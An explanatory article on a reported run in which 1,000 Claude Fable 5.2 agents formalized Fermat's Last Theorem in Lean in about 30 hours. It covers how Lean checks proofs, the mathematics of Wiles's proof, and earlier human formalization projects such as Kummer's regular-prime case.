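# How 1,000 Claude Fable 5.2 agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours

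## What was reported, and what it means to formalize a proof

On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that 1,000 copies of an early version of its language model Claude Fable 5.2 had together written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), a post by Lance Martin and four colleagues at the company, gives the time taken as 28.7 hours. Anthropic's launch announcement of the same day, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), rounds this to 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had already published a proof of the theorem in 1995, and an earlier Claude model had put a proof into computer-checkable form over 11 days in August 2026. Martin therefore writes that the new team "reproduced" the proof, and calls the run a toy experiment.

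Some reporters told it differently. An article on the Chinese news portal ifeng, 凤凰网's *最强Fable 5.2震撼发布！费马大定理30小时形式化，全面碾压Opus 5.5* (2026), credited the AI with proving the theorem independently, for the first time, in 30 hours. Further down, the same article mentions the earlier 11-day run, which leaves little of "first". It also has the researchers giving the agents no mathematical reference material, when in fact the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the August proof. A second ifeng piece, 凤凰网's *“全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026), has "proved" in its web title and "formal verification" in its summary. For the French site Numerama, Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, got the main point right: the agents translated the existing proof into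 a language that a computer can check line by line, and this is no new proof. (She and the second ifeng piece both place the earlier run in September. That is when Anthropic published it; the agents worked from 7 to 17 August.)

The mix-up is easy to understand, because although the agents didn't discover the argument, they did write a proof, as programmers of such systems use the word.

An agent is a copy of a language model that works in a loop. It issues a command or edits a file, receives the result, and continues based on that result. The harness is the software around the model: its tools, prompts, storage shared with other agents, and limits on what it can access. Output tokens are the pieces of text a model writes, often a word or part of a word, and their number is a rough measure of how much work a run took. The August run used about six billion.

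### The theorem, and what a paper proof leaves out

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n greater than 2. For n = 2 there are plenty of solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². The restriction to whole numbers matters too, since 1³ + 1³ equals the cube of the cube root of 2.

Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages, relied on many previously published results, and took months of painstaking work to verify (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). Wiles wrote for specialists, who would find a proof with every step written out unreadable, so he left some steps to the reader.

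Near the beginning, a number theorist will remark that it is enough to prove the theorem when n is 4 or an odd prime, and move on. This is because if n = m × p, then aⁿ = (aᵐ)ᵖ, so a solution with exponent n would yield a solution with exponent p. On paper, this argument takes one line, which is often omitted. A version for a computer must include proofs that every whole number above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, that powers multiply this way, and that aᵐ is not zero when a is not zero. *Proof Assistant Projects*, a collection of code in the proof language Lean, includes a theorem for a similar reduction, which states that if Fermat's Last Theorem holds for all primes from 5 up, it holds in general. Separate files deal with the exponents 3 and 4.

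Citations are the bigger gap between a paper and a formalization. A paper can cite centuries of published work, but a formalization starts from the small fraction of mathematics that has already been formalized, and everything else in the chain of references has to be added. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic's September post about the August run, cites this small starting point in explaining why people expected the job to take years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, heads a human project to formalize a modern proof of the theorem. In a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he puts the literature behind the August proof at thousands of pages and mentions that some papers in his field assume results that are merely "known to the experts". Readers of a paper can miss such an assumption, but in a formal proof it has to appear as either a proved theorem or an open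 assumption.

Formalizing a known proof means rewriting it in a language in which a computer can check every step. Whoever does this must also prove any steps the original leaves out. The result is greater certainty about a theorem, but mathematicians already had little doubt about this one. Buzzard wrote that mathematically the August formalization "tells us essentially nothing", because he had already been 99.9% sure of the proof, and most number theorists 100%. Anthropic also distinguishes this work, which checked a known proof, from recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

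### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Lean is a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs. A Lean file consists largely of definitions and theorems. A theorem has a statement, which follows a colon, and a proof, which follows the sign `:=`. Here is a small one about whole numbers, to the effect that any number added to itself gives an even number:

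```lean
theorem twice_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  refine ⟨n, ?_⟩
  exact (Nat.two_mul n).symm
```

`Nat` is Lean's name for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `∃ k` means "there is a k such that". The first line is the claim that for every whole number n there is a k with n + n = 2k. The second line sets k to n and leaves a hole, written `?_`, for the proof that n + n = 2n. The third line fills the hole with `Nat.two_mul`, a fact from Lean's library that 2n = n + n. The suffix `.symm` swaps the two sides of that equation.

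Lean builds a single object from these lines, a pair consisting of the number n and a proof that n + n = 2n. The whole system is based on treating every statement as a type, in the programmer's sense in which "whole number" and "text" are types, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. Lean then checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type. Ordinary compilers do something similar when they stop a programmer from multiplying a number by a name.

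A part of Lean called the kernel does this checking. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on Lean's internals, describes it as a program with "the minimum amount of machinery" for building expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. Given the pair above, the kernel confirms that n is a whole number and substitutes n for k in the statement. It then looks up `Nat.two_mul`, which it accepted earlier, and compares the resulting equation with the one the theorem requires. They match, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the second line had given n + 1 instead, the third line would have had to prove n + n = 2(n + 1). `Nat.two_mul` does not prove that equation, so Lean would have rejected the theorem.

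The kernel checks proofs but does not look for them. A proof can come from a mathematician, from one of the small proof-writing programs that Lean users call tactics (such as `refine` and `exact`), or from a language model that gets it wrong nine times out of ten. A mistake only produces an error message. Because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of who or what wrote it, an author's reliability matters much less than it does on paper, which makes it sensible to give such work to 1,000 agents.

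### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Hardly anyone starts a formalization from bare logic. Mathlib, the large community library of mathematics already formalized in Lean, supplies the groundwork, and it has long contained the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Without its comments, the code is this:

```lean
def FermatLastTheoremWith (R : Type*) [Semiring R] (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c : R, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

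def FermatLastTheoremFor (n : ℕ) : Prop := FermatLastTheoremWith ℕ n

def FermatLastTheorem : Prop := ∀ n ≥ 3, FermatLastTheoremFor n
```

The first definition states the claim for one exponent n and any semiring R, which is a number system in which one can add and multiply. The claim is that for all a, b and c in R, if none of them is zero, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. `∀` means "for all", and each arrow means "implies". The second definition takes R to be the whole numbers, written `ℕ` or `Nat`. The third covers every n from 3 upwards.

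When the kernel processes these lines, it checks that they make sense, for instance that R is the sort of system in which one can raise a to the power n. Whether the claim is true doesn't come into it. `FermatLastTheorem` is only a name for a claim, and a proof has to come from elsewhere. Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, an entry in an online list of problems for people and machines to solve, turns the name into a task:

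```lean
theorem fermat_last_theorem : FermatLastTheorem := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the theorem provisionally and prints a warning. In a large project, one person can state a milestone, mark it `sorry`, and let others build on it before anyone has proved it. A finished proof contains no `sorry`. The August formalization replaces the `sorry` after the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with a proof that takes 13 million lines.

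### Axioms, and how a missing proof shows up

Every chain of proofs has to begin somewhere, with statements that Lean accepts without proof. These are the axioms. Mathlib rests on three of them, which Lean's users call the standard axioms, and Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the official manual, writes them out:

- `propext`: if two statements each imply the other, they count as equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one object in it, one may pick an object from it, even with no rule for deciding which.
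- `Quot.sound`: if one groups objects by some relation, related objects land in the same group. Sorting the hours by what a clock face shows, for example, makes 1 and 13 the same hour.

None of this has anything to do with Fermat in particular. Most working mathematicians use all three without remarking on it.

Anyone can declare further axioms, though, and Lean cannot check that they are true. The manual gives the example of a file that declares a false statement as an axiom and then derives 2 = 5 in a single line. The kernel correctly accepts the derivation, since 2 = 5 does follow from the false axiom. `sorry` works the same way. Lean fills the hole with an axiom named `sorryAx`, from which anything follows.

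A reader who wants to know whether a theorem is fully proved therefore has to check which axioms its proof depends on. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists them all, including those used indirectly through other theorems. If `sorryAx` is on the list, part of the proof is missing. The pair of blue check marks beside a theorem in Lean's editor is weaker evidence because, according to the Lean manual's section on validating proofs, the marks appear even if another theorem used in the proof still contains a `sorry`. The list also shows whether the proof trusts the result of a calculation done by compiled code, in which case it depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as the much smaller kernel.

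Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a background paper on the August run, reports that the list for that proof contains only the three standard axioms.

### Is it the right statement?

Lean's kernel checks that a proof proves the statement in the file. Human readers have to judge whether that statement is the one people care about, because the kernel cannot check this. Lean's manual treats these as separate questions.

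A small change in wording can make a formal statement false or trivially true. According to an older copy of Mathlib's documentation on HepLean's site, `FermatLastTheoremWith` is false for whole numbers with exponent 2 and for real numbers with exponent 3, by the same examples as above. Choosing a false statement by mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody will manage to prove it and the failure will eventually attract attention. It is worse to choose one that is trivially true. This could happen with `FermatLastTheoremWith'`, a relaxed variant in Mathlib's current documentation whose name differs from the original only by an apostrophe. The variant allows solutions obtained by multiplying invertible numbers (those that have a reciprocal in the system) by a common factor. Over the whole numbers it is equivalent to the original, but over the fractions every number except zero is invertible,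 so it allows every solution and holds trivially. A proof of it for the fractions could be flawless, with no `sorry` and no odd axioms, and still not show that the equation has no solutions there.

The danger is slight for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, and a patient reader can check the three definitions by eye. Mathlib's statement still differs slightly from the textbook wording, with "not zero" in place of "positive" and "at least 3" in place of "greater than 2". Any reader can see that these differences don't matter, but Lean requires a proof. The code in *Proof Assistant Projects* includes one, a few lines long, that derives the version for positive whole numbers from Mathlib's.

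An author could also deliberately mislead readers. Lean lets users define new notation, so a familiar formula could in principle mean something else. The manual recommends its strictest checks when an author might do this, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. The remedy is to have someone other than the proof's author write the statement. In August, the humans at Anthropic wrote the one-line goal and left the rest to the agents. A separate program then confirmed that the theorem the agents had proved was the one in Mathlib.

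A mathematician who only wants to know that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms doesn't need to read the definitions used only in the many thousands of intermediate theorems. If the agents had defined some auxiliary object subtly wrong and still reached the final statement, that statement would still be proved, because the kernel checks each inference against the definitions actually in the file. But a mathematician who wants to build on the intermediate theorems does need to read those definitions, since they may not match what their names suggest.

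## The proof the computer had to check, 1637 to 1995

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of his copy of Diophantus's *Arithmetica* that he had a marvelous proof of the theorem, but that the margin was too small to hold it. He wrote down a proof for only one exponent, 4. He showed that any solution of x⁴ + y⁴ = z² in positive whole numbers would lead to another with smaller numbers. Positive whole numbers cannot shrink forever, so no solution exists. The whole theorem follows from the cases of 4 and the odd primes, so only the odd primes remained.

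For the next three centuries mathematicians took these a few at a time. Andrew Sutherland's *Fermat's Last Theorem* (2022), notes for a lecture at MIT, gives the chronology. Leonhard Euler proved the theorem for exponent 3 in 1753, with an error that could be fixed. Dirichlet and Legendre completed the proof for 5 in 1825, and Gabriel Lamé proved it for 7 in 1839. In 1847 Ernst Kummer proved it for every prime that passes a certain divisibility test, which only 37, 59 and 67 fail among the primes below 100. By 1993 computers had confirmed the theorem for all exponents up to four million, but infinitely many remained unproven.

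The proof that Andrew Wiles completed in 1994 covers every prime exponent from 5 up in a single argument. It assumes that a counterexample exists, builds a curve from it, and derives a contradiction from the curve's properties. According to Anthropic, the August formalization follows the version of this argument in *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1995), a long exposition for mathematicians by Darmon, Diamond and Richard Taylor. Taylor had helped Wiles finish the proof.

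### The Frey curve

An elliptic curve consists of the solutions to an equation y² = f(x), where f is a cubic with three different roots, plus one extra point "at infinity". Points on the curve can be added. The line through two points meets the curve at a third, and reflecting that third point in the x-axis gives their sum. The point at infinity acts as zero. Even Fermat's own case, exponent 4, involves such a curve, since any solution of x⁴ + y⁴ = z² gives a point with rational coordinates on v² = u³ − 4u.

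Now suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5, with no common factor among a, b and c. By swapping terms and changing signs, one can arrange that b is even and a is one less than a multiple of 4. Yves Hellegouarch, in his 1972 thesis, attached this elliptic curve to the supposed solution:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

It bears the name of Gerhard Frey, who saw in the mid-1980s what one might do with it.

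The roots of the cubic are 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ. The distances between them are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ, and by assumption the last of these is cᵖ. An elliptic curve of this shape has a discriminant equal to 16 times the squares of the three distances multiplied together, which here comes to 16(abc)²ᵖ. A change of variables removes a factor of 2¹² and leaves the smallest discriminant that any whole-number equation for the curve can have:

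minimal discriminant = 2⁻⁸(abc)²ᵖ

This is a whole number because b is even and p is at least 5. Apart from the power of 2, it is a perfect p-th power. This step uses Fermat's equation, because for arbitrary a and b the third distance would not generally be a p-th power.

The curve degenerates at the primes that divide its minimal discriminant. When numbers are replaced by their remainders on division by such a prime, some distinct roots of the cubic become equal. On the Frey curve, an odd prime can make two roots equal but never all three, because a and b have no common factor. A separate check rules out the worse kind of degeneration at 2. Number theorists call a curve with only the milder kind semistable. Its conductor, a second number attached to the curve, is the product of the primes where it degenerates, each taken once.

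The curve is strange because its minimal discriminant is so much larger than its conductor. For scale, a hypothetical counterexample with abc = 30 and p = 101 would give a conductor of 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 and a minimal discriminant with 296 digits. Lucien Szpiro conjectured that the minimal discriminant is at most a constant times roughly the sixth power of the conductor, and 30⁶ is only 729 million. Sutherland points out that this casts doubt on the curve's existence but doesn't disprove it. The proof uses a more precise fact: every odd prime in the minimal discriminant has an exponent divisible by p.

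### What it means for a curve to be modular

Frey suggested that his curve, if it existed, could not be modular. We can illustrate the term with the curve y² + y = x³ − x², which can be put into the usual form by completing the square. For each prime ℓ, we count the pairs (x, y) of remainders modulo ℓ that satisfy the equation, add one for the point at infinity, and compare the total with ℓ + 1.

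| Prime ℓ | Points modulo ℓ | ℓ + 1 minus points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 10 | −2 |

Next, take a product that at first sight has nothing to do with the curve. Start with q, multiply by (1 − qⁿ)² for every n from 1 up, and multiply again by (1 − q¹¹ⁿ)² for every n. The result begins

q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ + …

The coefficients of q², q³, q⁵ and q⁷ are −2, −1, 1 and −2, the same numbers as in the last column of the table. This match holds for every prime, including 11, the only prime where the curve degenerates.

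This series is a modular form. Write q = e^(2πiτ), where τ is a complex number with positive imaginary part, and the series becomes a function f of τ with a great deal of symmetry:

f((rτ + s)/(tτ + u)) = (tτ + u)² f(τ)

for all whole numbers r, s, t and u such that ru − st = 1 and t is a multiple of N. The exponent 2 on the right is the weight of the form and N is its level, in this case 11. The form is also a cusp form, which means that it vanishes at certain boundary points called cusps. In particular its series has no constant term.

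An elliptic curve is modular if some cusp form of weight 2 matches its point counts in this way at all but finitely many primes. We can then choose the matching form so that its level is the conductor of the curve. Work by Goro Shimura and Yutaka Taniyama in the 1950s and 1960s led to the conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Wiles (1995) recalls in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* that mathematicians had verified the conjecture numerically in many cases, but had proved it only for finitely many curves and others related to them in a simple way.

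Jean-Pierre Serre turned Frey's suggestion into a precise conjecture about modular forms, and Ken Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986. After that, anyone who proved that all semistable curves are modular would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Sutherland writes that mathematicians saw the connection as evidence of how hard the modularity conjecture must be, but Wiles began work on the conjecture as soon as he heard of Ribet's result.

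### Galois representations, and Mazur's theorem

Wiles used Galois representations to compare curves with modular forms. Counting points cannot prove that a curve is modular, because there are infinitely many primes to check.

An elliptic curve has p² points, counting those with complex coordinates, for which adding p copies of the point gives zero. These points add like pairs of remainders modulo p, and their coordinates are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. Galois theory studies the symmetries of such roots, which are permutations that preserve all sums and products. Complex conjugation, which swaps i and −i, is one example. Each symmetry permutes the p² points in a way that respects their addition, so one can write it as a 2 × 2 matrix of remainders modulo p. The rule that assigns a matrix to each symmetry is the curve's mod p Galois representation.

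These matrices contain information about the point counts. For all but finitely many primes ℓ, there is a symmetry called Frobenius at ℓ, and the two diagonal entries of its matrix add up to ℓ + 1 minus the number of points modulo ℓ, up to a multiple of p. The modular forms in question also have Galois representations, in which the same sum gives the coefficient of the ℓ-th power of q. A representation that comes from a modular form is itself called modular.

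Ribet's theorem requires the Frey curve's mod p representation to be irreducible, meaning that no group of p points, among the p², is mapped to itself by every symmetry. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor note that this follows from Barry Mazur's theorem from the 1970s, which lists the possible groups of rational points of finite order on an elliptic curve (points that reach zero when added to themselves often enough). The largest group on the list has 16 elements.

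Suppose that some group of p points did stay in place. Because the curve is semistable, either it or a closely related curve would have a rational point of order p. The three roots of the Frey cubic are rational, so together with zero they give four rational points whose order divides 2, and the related curve would also have four such points. Combining them with the point of order p gives at least 4p rational points of finite order. Since p is at least 5, there would be at least 20 of these points, but Mazur's list allows at most 16.

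The deduction takes only a paragraph, but it uses a list that comes from Mazur's long study of modular curves, whose points describe elliptic curves with some extra structure. Mazur finished that study years before anyone connected it with Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Starting at the prime 3

Wiles had to show that every semistable elliptic curve is modular. He could use a convenient prime, which need not be the exponent in Fermat's equation. If a curve's matrices modulo 3, 9, 27 and so on all come from one modular form, the curve is modular. The same is true for the powers of 5.

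Wiles chose 3 because a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell implies that the mod 3 representation of an elliptic curve is modular if it is irreducible. There are only 48 invertible 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3, and they form a solvable group, meaning one that can be built up in stages from commutative groups. This group also has a faithful copy among matrices of complex numbers. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor speak of "two accidents". Langlands and Tunnell had used methods from analysis to prove that representations by complex matrices with a solvable group come from modular forms, given one further condition that elliptic curves satisfy. Modulo 5 there are 480 invertible matrices and the group they form is not solvable, so the theorem does not apply.

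Wiles wrote that he spent several months on the prime 2 before he saw that he could use 3. He called this his first real breakthrough.

### R = T

The Langlands–Tunnell theorem gives only the matrices modulo 3. To pass from these to the matrices modulo 9, 27 and so on, Wiles proved what number theorists now call a modularity lifting theorem. Each matrix modulo 3 comes from 81 matrices modulo 9, because each of its four entries has three possible values modulo 9. A lift of the representation is a consistent choice of such matrices for all the symmetries. The elliptic curve provides one lift, and modular forms provide others. Wiles wanted to show that every lift satisfying certain conditions comes from a modular form. The curve's lift satisfies those conditions.

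He did this by comparing two rings, which are systems whose elements one can add and multiply. The first, R, is of a kind Mazur had introduced, and encodes each permitted lift as a map out of R. The second, T, does the same for the lifts that come from modular forms. Since every lift from a suitable modular form is permitted, there is a map from R onto T. The hard part is to show that R is no larger than T. If R = T, the curve's lift must come from a modular form.

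Darmon, Diamond and Taylor give an example of T using two modular forms of level 57. One has coefficients 1, −2, 0 and 6 at the primes 2, 5, 7 and 13, and the other has −2, 1, 3 and −6. Corresponding coefficients differ by a multiple of 3, so the forms share a mod 3 representation. T consists of all pairs (x, y) of 3-adic numbers that agree modulo 3, where a 3-adic number is a consistent list of remainders modulo 3, 9, 27 and so on. This T has just two maps to the 3-adic numbers, (x, y) ↦ x and (x, y) ↦ y, one for each form. If R = T, the permitted lifts to matrices of 3-adic numbers are exactly those of the two forms.

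In the spring of 1991 Wiles found a way to test whether R = T by comparing two sizes. The size computed from T measures how closely a chosen modular form agrees with the others. In the example it is 3, because the two forms agree modulo 3 but not modulo 9. The size computed from R measures how much room the conditions leave for small variations of the chosen form's lift. If the size from R is no larger than the size from T, then R = T.

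The proof begins with the tightest conditions. To handle this case, Taylor and Wiles loosen the conditions at extra primes, chosen to leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, then by 9, by 27 and so on. They can describe exactly how T grows and bound how much R grows. In the limit, this shows that R is no larger than T. Most semistable curves need looser conditions, so Wiles then relaxes the conditions one prime at a time and shows that the size from R never grows by more than the size from T.

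### The switch between 3 and 5

This proves that a semistable curve is modular if its mod 3 representation is irreducible. Infinitely many semistable curves don't meet that condition, and the Frey curve might be one of them.

For the curves that fail, Wiles uses the prime 5 instead of 3. A semistable curve cannot have reducible representations at both primes. If it did, the symmetries would map a cyclic group of 15 of its points to itself, and the curve would correspond to a rational point on the modular curve X₀(15). X₀(15) has exactly eight rational points, four of which are cusps and do not correspond to elliptic curves. Sutherland checks the other four and finds that none corresponds to a semistable curve. The simplest curves they represent have conductor 50 = 2 × 5², and a semistable curve's conductor is not divisible by the square of any prime.

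So the mod 5 representation is irreducible. There is still no Langlands–Tunnell theorem to show that it is modular, and Wiles gets around this by bringing in a second curve. Call the original curve E. He shows that there is another semistable curve, E′, with the same mod 5 representation as E and an irreducible mod 3 representation. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The mod 3 representation of E′ is modular, by Langlands–Tunnell.
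2. By the lifting theorem at 3, E′ itself is modular.
3. Its mod 5 representation is therefore modular, and E has the same one.
4. By the lifting theorem at 5, E is modular.

Either way, every semistable elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular, and the Frey curve would have to be modular too.

### Down to level 2

The matching modular form would have weight 2 and a level equal to the conductor, the product of the primes that divide abc. This level could be enormous, and many forms exist at large levels, so there is no contradiction yet.

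Ribet's theorem, known as level lowering, applies to a modular elliptic curve whose mod p representation is irreducible. If a prime divides the curve's conductor exactly once and its exponent in the minimal discriminant is a multiple of p, then there is a modular form with the same mod p representation whose level is the conductor divided by that prime. Mazur's theorem gives the irreducibility, and Wiles's theorem gives the modularity.

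In 2⁻⁸(abc)²ᵖ, the exponent of every odd prime is a multiple of 2p, so the odd primes drop out of the level. The exponent of 2 is 8 less than a multiple of 2p, and p does not divide 8, so 2 stays. The level is therefore 2 for any counterexample. In the imaginary case with abc = 30 and p = 101, the primes 3 and 5 drop out because each has exponent 202, which is twice 101. The prime 2 stays because its exponent is 194, which is not a multiple of 101.

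A nonzero cusp form of weight 2 and level 2 would therefore have to exist. To count such forms, take all the values of τ, treat two of them as the same point if a symmetry of level N carries one to the other, and fill in the cusps. The result is a surface called X₀(N), and the number of independent cusp forms of weight 2 and level N equals its genus, the number of holes in it. A standard formula gives the genus:

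genus = 1 + μ/12 − ν₂/4 − ν₃/3 − ν∞/2

Here μ is the number of times the surface covers the corresponding surface of level 1, ν₂ and ν₃ count the points with an extra symmetry of order 2 or 3, and ν∞ counts the cusps. For level 2 these numbers are 3, 1, 0 and 2:

1 + 3/12 − 1/4 − 0 − 2/2 = 0

X₀(2) has no holes, so there is no such form. For comparison, at level 11 the numbers are 12, 0, 0 and 2, which gives a genus of 1. The one form at that level is the series that matched the table of point counts.

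A counterexample with a prime exponent of 5 or more would thus require a modular form that does not exist. Fermat had already proved the theorem for exponent 4, and Euler for exponent 3.

### The gap of 1993

Wiles first presented a proof in three lectures in Cambridge, England, from 21 to 23 June 1993. Kevin Buzzard, then a graduate student, writes on his Xena blog that he found the first lecture completely incomprehensible and skipped the other two.

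The lectures relied on a different way of bounding the size computed from R. Wiles had taken it from a recent construction by Matthias Flach, which he believed he had extended into an Euler system. Nick Katz and Luc Illusie read this part critically, and their questions led Wiles to discover that it was incomplete. By the fall of 1993 he thought it might be flawed. Taylor joined him in January 1994 to try to repair it. In the spring they also began looking for a new argument at the prime 2, but that search stalled at the end of August.

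In September Wiles took a last look at the Euler system, mainly to find out what was wrong with it. He writes that on 19 September he saw "in a flash" that he could rescue the approach with the extra primes, which he had abandoned in 1991. He and Taylor checked the details over the next few days. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, writes that their joint paper "does not close this gap but circumvents it". According to a review reproduced in the course materials *Math 252*, the published proof is very close to the outline in the lectures. Both descriptions fit, because the plan survived but the method of proving one essential bound changed.

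An expert audience could follow the plan of the proof without noticing the gap, which readers found only when they worked through the details. In a Lean version, the missing bound would have remained a `sorry` until somebody proved it.

### The proofs behind the proof

The published proof consists of two 1995 papers, of 109 and 20 pages. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's exposition is longer, at 154 pages in its first printing, yet it mostly refers the reader elsewhere for the proofs of the theorems of Mazur, Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet. Specialists had accepted those theorems years earlier, but a formalization has to prove them too, at least in the cases the argument uses.

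These proofs come from quite different parts of mathematics. Langlands and Tunnell rely on analysis, including the trace formula, while Mazur and Ribet study the arithmetic of modular curves. Even the statement that a modular form has a Galois representation depends on theory that Martin Eichler and Shimura began in the 1950s. That theory involves the Jacobians of modular curves, which are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. Buzzard adds in his Xena post that the August code also had to develop Fontaine theory, which describes how Galois representations behave at the same prime that the matrices are taken modulo. Each subject has its own prerequisites, many of which Mathlib lacked.

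Darmon, Diamond and Taylor also ask the reader, as an exercise, to derive a genus formula and use it to find the genus of X₀(p) for a prime p. The final contradiction depends on the case p = 2. A number theorist can do this calculation in a few lines, but in Lean someone has to construct the surface first, or else find another proof that the cusp form does not exist.

The main proof uses only the statements of Mazur's, Ribet's and the Langlands–Tunnell theorems, so the work can be divided. Once those statements are in Lean, one group can prove Mazur's theorem while another proves Ribet's and a third assembles the final contradiction. A formalizer can also look for a proof that needs less of the older literature, as Buzzard did when he chose a more modern one for his project.

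## Human attempts to formalize the theorem, 2005 to mid-2026

According to Anthropic's post on the August run, the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing Wiles's proof ten years after it appeared. The early results covered single exponents. *Mechanised theorem proving*, a master's thesis (Oosterhuis, 2007), formalized exponents 3 and 4 in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Neither case requires Wiles's methods.

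The theorem was also on Freek Wiedijk's *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, a well-known web page that tracks which of 100 theorems people have formalized in any of more than a dozen proof assistants. Wiedijk took the theorems from a 1999 "top 100" that he calls rather arbitrary. Many are results that students learn early, such as the irrationality of √2 or the birthday problem. He marks the difficult ones and reports a colleague's opinion that the rest are no serious challenge "given a week or two".

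*Formalising Fermat* (Buzzard, 2022) counted 98 of the 100 theorems on the list as formalized. Kexing Ying, an Imperial College undergraduate, had formalized the 98th, on fair games, and two other people had formalized it in a different system. By December 2023 the count was 99, and the only theorem left was Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof takes thousands of pages.

Specialists did not expect the theorem to be formalized quickly. In June 2023 a participant in the Lean community's online chat raised the idea of doing it in two weeks, in a thread that included Commelin, Buzzard and Loreaux (2023). Jireh Loreaux replied that it was ludicrous to think one person or even a team could manage this "at this point in time". He was surely right about 2023, but the August run took 11 days.

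### Kummer's argument in Lean

Before August 2026, the largest part of the theorem that anyone had completely formalized was the case of regular prime exponents, which Kummer proved in 1847. *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (Best, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2025) describes that work. The formalized proof does not use elliptic curves.

Let p be an odd prime, and let ζ be a complex number other than 1 with ζᵖ = 1. Then

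xᵖ + yᵖ = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) ⋯ (x + ζᵖ⁻¹y)

so a solution of Fermat's equation turns zᵖ into a product of p factors. Among the ordinary whole numbers, if factors with no common divisor multiply to a p-th power, each of them is itself a p-th power, give or take a sign. This depends on unique factorization into primes. In the number system generated by ζ, unique factorization fails for every p from 23 up.

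Kummer found a substitute for unique factorization. In today's terms, he factored ideals instead of numbers, and ideals factor uniquely even where numbers don't. The multiples of a single number form a principal ideal, but there may be other ideals too. Mathematicians sort ideals into classes, with all the principal ideals in one class, and the number of classes is called the class number h. When h is 1, every ideal is principal and numbers factor uniquely.

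Suppose that p divides none of x, y and z. The factors then have no common divisor, so the multiples of x + ζy form the p-th power of some ideal I. The classes form a group of size h, so if p does not divide h, an ideal whose p-th power is principal must itself be principal. The ideal I therefore consists of the multiples of some number α, and x + ζy is αᵖ times a unit (a number whose reciprocal is also in the system). When p is at least 5, comparing this equation with its complex conjugate leads to a contradiction. The exponent 3 has a separate proof.

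An odd prime p is regular if it does not divide h, the class number of the pth cyclotomic field. For p = 23 the class number is 3, so unique factorization fails, but Kummer's argument still works. For p = 37 the class number is 37, and the argument fails because an ideal's 37th power can be principal even when the ideal is not. Infinitely many primes are irregular, so this method cannot prove the whole theorem.

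If p divides one of x, y and z, the factors share the divisor 1 − ζ and the argument needs a second part. Kummer considered a more general equation, with an extra power of 1 − ζ on the right-hand side, and showed that any solution leads to another with a smaller power. This is a descent, as in Fermat's own proof for exponent 4. Each step requires absorbing a stray unit into a p-th power. This is possible because, when p is regular, any unit that differs from an ordinary whole number by a multiple of p is the p-th power of another unit, a result known as Kummer's lemma.

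The team finished the first part on 13 October 2022, a little under a year after starting. They then assumed Kummer's lemma, deduced the second part from it, and looked for a proof of the lemma that they could formalize in Lean. The usual modern proofs rely on class field theory or on a p-adic formula for the class number, and Mathlib had neither. Best and colleagues went back to David Hilbert's theorems 90 to 94, from the 1890s, where class field theory began. They say they had not known theorems 91, 92 and 94 before the project. Theorem 90 was already in Mathlib, and theorem 92 was the hardest part of the formalization.

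They submitted their paper in October 2024, just under three years after the start. The code is only about 10,000 lines long, but much of the effort went into moving everything from Lean 3 to the incompatible Lean 4 and contributing more than 200 accepted changes to Mathlib.

One problem the team encountered was a definition that was mathematically correct but unusable. Each number field has a ring of integers, its counterpart of the whole numbers. Whenever Lean had to multiply two elements of this ring, the old definition made it search for a rule by which the entire field could act on the ring. No such rule exists, but each search took Lean a long time to fail, and Lean repeated it many times. With others from the Mathlib community, the team changed the type of the ring in the definition, which eliminated the search. They conclude that one has to test definitions by using them to prove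 nontrivial theorems.

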